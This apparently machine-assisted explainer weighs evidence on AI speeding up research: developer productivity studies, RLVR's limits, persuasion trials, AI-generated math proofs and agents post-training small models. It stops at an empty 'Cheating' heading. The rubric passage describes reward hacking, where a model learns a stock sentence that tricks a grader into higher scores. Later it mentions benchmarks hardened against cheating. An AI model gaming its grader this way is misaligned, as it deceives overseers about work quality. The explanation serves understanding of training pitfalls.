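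Stage 5 requires each generation to be better than the last at producing its successor. The rise from 3 to 52 times on Anthropic's test shows that newer models are better at one part of that work, so the condition is partly met. But people directed the work of building those models. To tell whether a loop is running, we would need to know how much of each model's improvement came from its predecessor's work rather than from new ideas, more data or more computing power.

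The closest evidence on this question comes from OpenAI's November interviews. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

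## Do the gains depend on the user's expertise?

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI describe people who build language models, so they can't show whether less skilled users would have gained as much. To test whether the models multiply expertise, we need studies that compare users with different levels of skill. Many exist, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

Some of the contradiction comes from the word "multiply". A tool that multiplies everyone's output by the same factor still adds more output for experts than for novices, because experts produce more to begin with. If Willison and Goedecke are right, experts should also gain by a larger factor, whereas a tool that substitutes for expertise should give novices the larger factor. Most studies report percentage gains, which measure the factor. To tell which group gained more output, we also need to know how much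 each produced beforehand.

### Studies of the early tools

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents while their company introduced a tool that suggested replies. According to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), productivity rose by 14 to 15% on average and by 34% for novices. The most skilled agents had no measurable gain, perhaps because the tool mostly suggested what they would have written anyway. Customers tend to bring the same problems, though, so the result may not apply to less repetitive jobs.

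Early programming tools seemed to follow the same pattern. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three field experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested code. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated among juniors, and senior developers who knew their code had little or none, though estimates for these subgroups are even less precise than the overall estimate.

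Experts seemed to lose time with AI in a trial that METR (2026) has since revisited. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 issues in their own open-source projects, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each issue. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet believed it had made them faster. That mismatch is a good reason to distrust studies that rely only on people's own estimates of the time they save.

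The trial had no novices, so the idea that AI helps beginners and hinders experts came from comparing different studies of different tasks. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 productivity studies published up to 2025. They expressed each effect in standard deviations so that task times and amounts of code could go on one scale. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure differed reliably from zero. The effect did not differ significantly between students and experienced developers, though with so few studies the analysis could easily have missed a difference.

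The slowdown METR measured may therefore have come from the projects as much as from the developers. Laboratory tasks are short and new to everyone, whereas a maintainer of an old project already knows where everything is and the model has to work it out each time.

### METR's second trial

In August 2025 METR began a new trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, but the central estimate for the returning developers had moved from a clear slowdown to a sizeable speedup.

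METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

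For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. The total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

Developers had also started to run several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup and is redesigning the study. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration". So the 2025 slowdown is out of date as evidence that experts gain nothing from AI. The new trial can't show whether experts gain more than other people, because its participants had a median of ten years' experience.

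### Agents in everyday programming

Two studies from 2026 followed developers as they moved from autocomplete to agents, and both compared groups within the same data. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Their main measure was commits, the batches of changes that programmers save as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to about 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%.

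Developers' gains from agents that work alongside them varied with how active the developers had been before adopting the agents. The last column below is the product of the first two, so it is approximate.

| Developers, by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
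| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

Both sides of the argument could cite this table. The least active developers' commits grew by a much larger factor, which cut the ratio of commits between the most and least active from about 52 to about 26. But the most active developers added far more commits, so the absolute gap widened.

Activity is only a rough measure of skill, since an excellent engineer who rarely publishes code would fall in the least active quarter. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI. They found a lasting rise of 23%, against 109% for agents that work alongside the developer, so timing could explain part of the gain from agents but not most of it.

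*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a better measure of expertise, people's job grades. It studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2.

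Some of that rise would probably have happened without AI. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level. They also found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

In the months after adoption, AI raised output by an average of 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the "staff" grade above them. The differences among these grades weren't statistically significant. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because people who had written little code could now contribute more. The age of the code mattered more than an engineer's grade. Output rose by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain couldn't be distinguished from zero. That fits METR's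 early finding that AI slowed developers down, though the newer projects also used more modern technology.

The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and the estimated average effect of adoption ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. Even the most junior engineer there could already program professionally, so we can't infer from equal gains across grades that someone who couldn't program would gain as much.

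### Why some studies find that the best gain most

GitClear, which sells tools for measuring programmers' output, reached a conclusion closer to Willison's. It compared more than 2,000 developers' output with their own output a year earlier, according to LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026). The heaviest AI users had improved by 81%, regular users by 12%, and non-users hardly at all. The heaviest users had already been among the top performers.

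But GitClear grouped people by how much they used AI, and someone with a lot to build this year will probably use AI more and write more code, whether or not AI increases their output. For this reason, He and colleagues did not treat the same pattern among heavy users at their company as causal. GitClear's result shows that productive developers have taken up AI eagerly, but it is weak evidence that AI would help them more than it would help others.

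Two other studies are harder to dismiss. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions in the work of 160,097 developers. According to a summary by He and colleagues, the gains went mostly to experienced people. In *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, Ye (2025) used the launch of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, to study open-source projects run by American public companies. Senior developers produced more code after the launch, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye's explanation is that code had become a poorer way to prove one's ability, so juniors with careers to build turned to more creative work. Which group appears to gain more therefore depends on whether a study measures the amount of code or the value of projects.

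### From code to finished products

The size of the gain also depends on what researchers count. In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits rose 180%, but the number of projects people worked on rose only 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that developers offer to users, rose only 30%. They attribute the smaller increases to human bottlenecks, since AI may produce code quickly but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide when it is ready.

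Their model treats each stage of production as a mixture of what arrives from the stage before and human effort. Set everything to 1 before AI arrives and hold human effort constant. If the earlier stage then produces *x* times as much, their estimates imply that the next stage produces

(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Autocomplete raised the number of lines written to 3.28 times its earlier level. Putting that into the formula gives 1.54 times as many files changed. Repeating the calculation stage by stage gives 1.30 times as many commits and eventually 1.09 times as many releases. The measured values were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. If *x* grows without limit, the formula approaches 1.59, so even an endless supply of code would raise the next stage's output by no more than 59%.

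Demirer and colleagues chose the two constants to fit the autocomplete data, so the close match is expected. Agents are a better test of the formula, and they did better than it predicts at the middle stages. This is probably because agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests, which has begun to shift the bottleneck.

More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, with little change on SourceForge, an older download site. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. MIT Sloan, summarising the work, also notes no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Those apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies build for their own use.

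Human review became less of a bottleneck at the company studied by He and colleagues. Each reviewer's load doubled, while the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. If experts' close attention had been keeping quality up, we might expect more bad code to get through.

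The available measures show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. These coarse measures would miss the code slowly becoming harder to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents consistently made code more complex and set off more automatic warnings, which suggests this is possible. Still, anyone who argues that experts must read every change has to explain why quality didn't drop suddenly when the company stopped doing so.

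### People who lack the skill

Helping a professional work faster is different from enabling someone to do work they could not have done at all. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a larger board. One group had an agent that edited their code, which directly tested whether the tool could substitute for the user's own skill. The other group had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

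With the chatbot, students who had scored higher on an earlier quiz about web programming wrote more accurate programs. With the agent, nearly everyone did well and quiz scores made no detectable difference, so for this task the agent replaced the missing knowledge. But agent users understood their programs less well, and those with lower quiz scores understood them least. When all the students had to extend their programs without an agent, those who had used one earlier did only slightly better, despite starting from more accurate code.

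The game was small, and anyone could check it by playing. The students also had more than five years of coding experience on average, so "novice" here means someone who knew little about building websites. The groups might have differed on a harder program.

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, asked 100 students to build small web applications through written requests alone, without seeing any code. Students with better scores on a computer science test built better applications (a correlation of 0.39), as did better writers (0.29). Knowledge of programming therefore helps even when users can't see the code. But the test scores account for only about 15% of the variation in how well students' applications turned out. The study also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show which students the tool helped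 most. A student who could have built nothing alone might have gained more than the student with the highest mark.

Users report more trouble checking an agent's work than instructing it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had used agents on a course project. 61% thought they could instruct an agent to produce the result they wanted, but only 36% thought they could judge whether its code was correct, and 52% did not believe they could write tests. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compared professional developers with novices and people who don't program, and He and colleagues cite it as finding that access to AI widens the gap in people's ability to check and debug code. These results are about confidence and working habits, though, and a randomised trial of non-programmers using 2026 models would be much better evidence.

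The best trial of novices comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on tasks that included growing cells and copying DNA. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

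Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and other results suggest there was one. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

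The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had little way to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that depends on handling equipment. So mid-2025 models did not supply enough of the missing expertise for novices to finish. The trial included no experts, so it can't show whether they would have gained more. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes.

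### Which version of "multiplier" survives

Experts do not generally gain by the largest factor. Engineers at different grades gained about equally, and less active developers gained by a larger factor than the most active. But people who produce more to begin with usually gain more work in absolute terms, and expertise still matters when someone has to judge, extend or finish what the model produced. The checking-cost model predicts that expertise will matter more where results are harder to check. The students could test a game by clicking on it, and knowledge hardly affected their results. In the laboratory, a mistake might not show for days, and few novices finished even with help.

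It is less clear what kind of expertise will keep its value, because some of the gain may come from skill with the tools themselves. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by about 12% on first adopting AI and had doubled after nine months of use. Developers may have learned to use the tools better, but the models were also improving, and the study couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found one as large as the effects of the real releases.

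Demirer and colleagues think most of the improvement came from better models rather than from users' practice. Among the first adopters of Claude Code, the gain fell and then levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. If practice were the main cause, we would expect a steadier rise. A newcomer gets the better model on the first day, without needing nine months of practice.

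## Does ability stop where automatic checking stops?

A better model helps its users immediately, but perhaps only in the kinds of work that its training improved. Because RLVR needs a program to grade each answer, we should expect fast progress on checkable tasks and slow progress elsewhere. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which proposes learning from expert demonstrations instead, calls RLVR "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks".

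The strongest version of this prediction is that models are of little use where results can't be checked automatically. A weaker version is that ability falls off gradually as results get harder to check. The weakest is that the same abilities reach checkable work first and other work later. To decide between these versions, we need tasks that people have graded, because tests with answer keys only cover checkable work.

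### Office work, graded by people who do it

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report a very broad test of this kind, run at MIT. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do, and kept tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected realistic examples of 6,648 of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

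Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Computing was slightly behind sales and social work, but it should have been far ahead if models were useful only where a machine can check the result.

| Job family | Acceptable without edits | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 hours |
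| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The computing tasks were longer, but length made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.76, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. By that estimate, the difference in average length explains roughly four of the seven points between computing and sales. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data on software and research tasks, the slope was four times as steep, so a tenfold increase in length would lower success from 60% to about 34%.

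A steep curve produces what Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave", in which models almost always fail at tasks above a certain length until a better model comes out and almost always succeeds at them. A flat curve produces a "rising tide", in which each new model does a little better on short and long tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%, and newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. The use of RLVR grew enormously during that period, so if it had helped only with checkable work, the gains should have been concentrated in a few job families.

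If the trend continued, the best models would produce acceptable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, but Mertens and colleagues consider this a particularly fast scenario. They also find that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This doubling is so fast mainly because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length of task at which models succeed 60% of the time.

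The study probably understates how far ahead software is, because every task had to fit in a prompt and the models were told to answer in 700 words or fewer, without opening files or running anything. Programmers' agents gain much of their strength from running code and trying again. The raters also judged each answer by how it read, since they couldn't wait to see whether it worked. A bad sales plan is harder to spot than a wrong formula, so some of the similarity between fields may come from raters marking the softer ones more leniently.

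Software offers another comparison, because tests check only part of what makes code good. The empty functions in the Bun port and the added complexity of agents' code suggest that agents are weaker in qualities that tests don't check, such as whether the next programmer can understand the code. But ability declines gradually, since the company where developers doubled their pull requests still merged most of them.

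### Persuasion

Persuasion is further from anything a program can mark. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute that pitted models against people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The models' opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses.

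The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a later experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the models' advantage came from volume. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The models' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

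Even a tie with some of the world's best debaters is hard to explain if models' ability stops where automatic checking stops. The models were general-purpose, and the researchers gave them instructions but no special training. Persuasion is unusual, though, because an argument can succeed without being right. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A legal opinion or the design of a booking system has to be right as well as convincing, so we shouldn't expect models to outdo experts at such work just because they can out-argue them.

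### Training without an answer key

Developers can also extend reinforcement learning to work that a program can't mark by having a second model grade it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each task. RLVR is the special case in which the list has a single criterion, such as whether the answer matches the known one. For a marketing plan, a simplified version with invented numbers works like this:

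1. An expert or a model writes the rubric. A plan earns 4 points for identifying its customers, 3 for a budget that adds up, 2 for anticipating competitors' responses, and 1 for saying when to abandon the campaign.
2. The model in training writes four plans.
3. A grading model reads each plan and decides which criteria it meets.
4. The training program adds up the points and divides by 10. Suppose the plans score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.
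5. The program converts the scores into advantages. These are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the program adjusts the weights just as it does in RLVR.

Rubrics allow partial credit. None of these four plans met every criterion, so a pass-or-fail check would have given them all the same reward and the model would have learned nothing. Rubrics can improve training on checkable work too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution even when its final answer is correct. It also cites work in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

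The weakness is reward hacking. Suppose the model happens to add "Competitors may respond by cutting their prices" to a plan that had scored 0.7. A careless grader awards the 2 points for anticipating competitors, and the score rises to 0.9, although the plan is no better. Training then reinforces that sentence. The model will happen to produce it more often than a real analysis of the market, because the same sentence fits every plan, while an analysis has to be done afresh for each one. Eventually every plan contains the sentence, and the scores have risen although the plans are no better.

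Developers can tighten the criterion, use a stronger grader or have people inspect samples, but the model may then find a trick that the new check misses. Training with rubrics therefore works only as far as the grader can distinguish good work from work that merely looks good. Human graders have the same problem. In the persuasion experiments, people's sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Rewarding a model for producing that feeling would train it to make things up.

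Still, the need for human graders has been less of an obstacle than some experts expected. In June 2025 Terence Tao doubted that a laboratory could hire enough people to grade long proofs for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Soon after, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker, and three former winners graded them. OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning but kept the details secret, so we can't tell how it scored proofs during training.

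### Mathematics that few people can check

Models have since moved from Olympiad problems, which have known solutions, to problems nobody had solved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the claimed solutions cover about 9% of the problems. One manuscript claims a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a person would instantly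 win a Fields Medal for it.

Few people could judge such a result, but a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest depend on human readers, and errors soon appeared. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) points out that the three came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs.

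Nobody appears to have published a count of the results that independent mathematicians have confirmed. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the 700 works to be correct or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried most about the results without Lean proofs. If he is right about the majority, the model usually reasons correctly even where no program has checked its work.

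A Lean proof is also limited because it shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that either matches what the accompanying paper says. In September, OpenAI released a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper, so readers could not rely on it to confirm the argument they had read. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so the discovery probably stands.

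Mathematicians also have to decide whether a result is new and whether it matters, which is difficult for some of the manuscripts. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. The essay's author asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and the reply called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". Either the proof is wrong or GPT-5.6 Sol cannot recognise a correct one, in which case it would be a poor grader for training a model that is better at mathematics.

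These results also bear on whether models only multiply expertise. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the model was doing the mathematician's work, whereas Tao steered ChatGPT at every turn of their conversation. Sutherland regards the claim as unverified until other people can use the model and reproduce the results. OpenAI's staff also organised the release, and a person edited the paper on the Riemann hypothesis.

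### New ability, or the same ability more often?

A model that proves new theorems would seem to have learned something in training that it could not do before. But the best-known study of what RLVR adds found that it mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions of the same models after RLVR. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

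1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RLVR, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RLVR, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training nearly triples the score on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, in mathematics, code and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

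Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were simply guessing. They read the solutions behind the rarest correct answers on a set of school problems, and for 24 of 25 problems the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They concluded that RLVR makes a model produce its good answers more often but adds no new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend what the model could solve.

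One early reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), argues that an attempt should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and that RLVR looks better by that measure. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger objection. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, and its true success rate is 1/8, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's other ways of solving problems rarer. So pass@256 may fall overall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

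Chen and colleagues found both effects in a model with 7 billion weights. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. They then trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. The model would learn nothing from such problems under GRPO, but their method penalises each wrong answer directly, which pushes the model to try something else. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of only three of the competition's 30 problems.

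Failing 256 times does not prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it still has about a 60% chance of failing all 256. Some of the "new" solutions may therefore be ones the model could already produce, but very rarely.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of their ability, followed by ordinary GRPO, and repeated this for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models', while plain RLVR lowered it by half a point. This shows that training can add ability, but it also supports Yue and colleagues' view that new ways of solving problems tend to come from a teacher.

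New ability is harder to distinguish from more reliable ability on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the proof in about one attempt in 27,000, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the proof more than a third of the time. It can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

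*Composition-RL* (2026) found evidence of this. One model trained on problems made by joining two others reached 78.38% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 58.49% when trained on the original problems alone. This may be how RLVR contributes to long mathematical proofs, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about its model for anyone to tell.

The dispute was still open in November 2026, when *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that RLVR changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position that fits the evidence well. It argues that RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Much of the evidence comes from models with 4 to 32 billion weights,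 and far longer training on larger models might produce more new behaviour.

### Wall, slope or order of arrival

If RLVR mostly makes existing ability more reliable, most of that ability must come from pretraining, which uses text about law, sales and politics as well as mathematics. This would explain why models can argue and write management plans without a program to grade them. But a model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts is very useful if a program can check 256 attempts and pick out one that passes. Without such a program, someone has to read all 256, or accept the first and be wrong 98% of the time. Two equally able models can therefore seem very different to their users if only one model's work can be checked automatically, which may be why so many people who use them at work think ability stops where automatic checking stops.

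The evidence fits a gradual decline in ability much better than a sharp cutoff. Models produce acceptable work in every job family that Mertens and colleagues tested, but where checks are weak they are less dependable and their failures are harder for users to detect. Models also tend to become capable of checkable work first, because laboratories can train them on it more easily. But the order isn't strict. Models were out-arguing champion debaters while OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most half-day research tasks on their own, and many of those tasks involved code.

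## Can AI agents train other language models?

Outsiders can give an agent the research job of post-training a small language model and measure the results themselves. Autonomous post-training is stage 2 of the five stages, and it has better public evidence than any later stage because several groups published their set-ups, scores and logs in 2026.

### A ten-hour run, step by step

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave each agent a small base model, one benchmark to improve it on, one graphics chip and ten hours. They supplied no training data and no starter code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B, a Google base model with about 4 billion weights, better at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The run went like this:

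1. The agent measured the starting point. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems.
2. It searched the web for programming exercises to train on, and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test's own problems.
3. It wrote a program for supervised finetuning on 203,178 examples and started it. Nearly six hours later the job was 38% complete and timed out.
4. With just under four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time the training finished.
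5. The trained model would not load. The agent worked out that a configuration file was missing, downloaded it, and measured a score of 28.7%.
6. It trained again on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3%, and submitted that version.

The agent's own model calls cost $4.62. Its worst mistake was in planning, since a few minutes of progress would have shown that the first job could not finish in time. It recovered without help, but by then it had used more than half of its ten hours. For comparison, the official post-trained versions of the benchmark's four base models average 71.5% on HumanEval.

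### How far the agents got

Rank and colleagues repeated the exercise with four base models and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code, function calling (using other software by writing correct commands), creative writing and health advice. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent, and the models it trained averaged 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5% before post-training, and the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%.

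The rise from 7.5% to 23.2% overstates how much the training improved the models' abilities. A base model often produces the right answer in the wrong format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the base models scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the same models averaged 18.1% across the whole benchmark without further training. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Reaching 50% would probably require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or distillation from a stronger model.

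Results also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 4.6 raised scores on function calling from 1.5% to 75.9%, but on competition mathematics only from 1.7% to 5%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google had to build a model for every kind of user, while the agent could sacrifice all the model's other abilities to raise its score on one test.

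Scores have since risen. The most recent official results in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) come from a version of the benchmark that its developers hardened against cheating in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 leads those results with 33.84%, which closes 60% of the gap between the base models and the official versions, up from 36% for the previous best agent. In the paper's own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 36.36%, but it had written guidance and pre-downloaded datasets. In ten of its runs it also used a larger model as a teacher, which the rules allow.

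### Cheating

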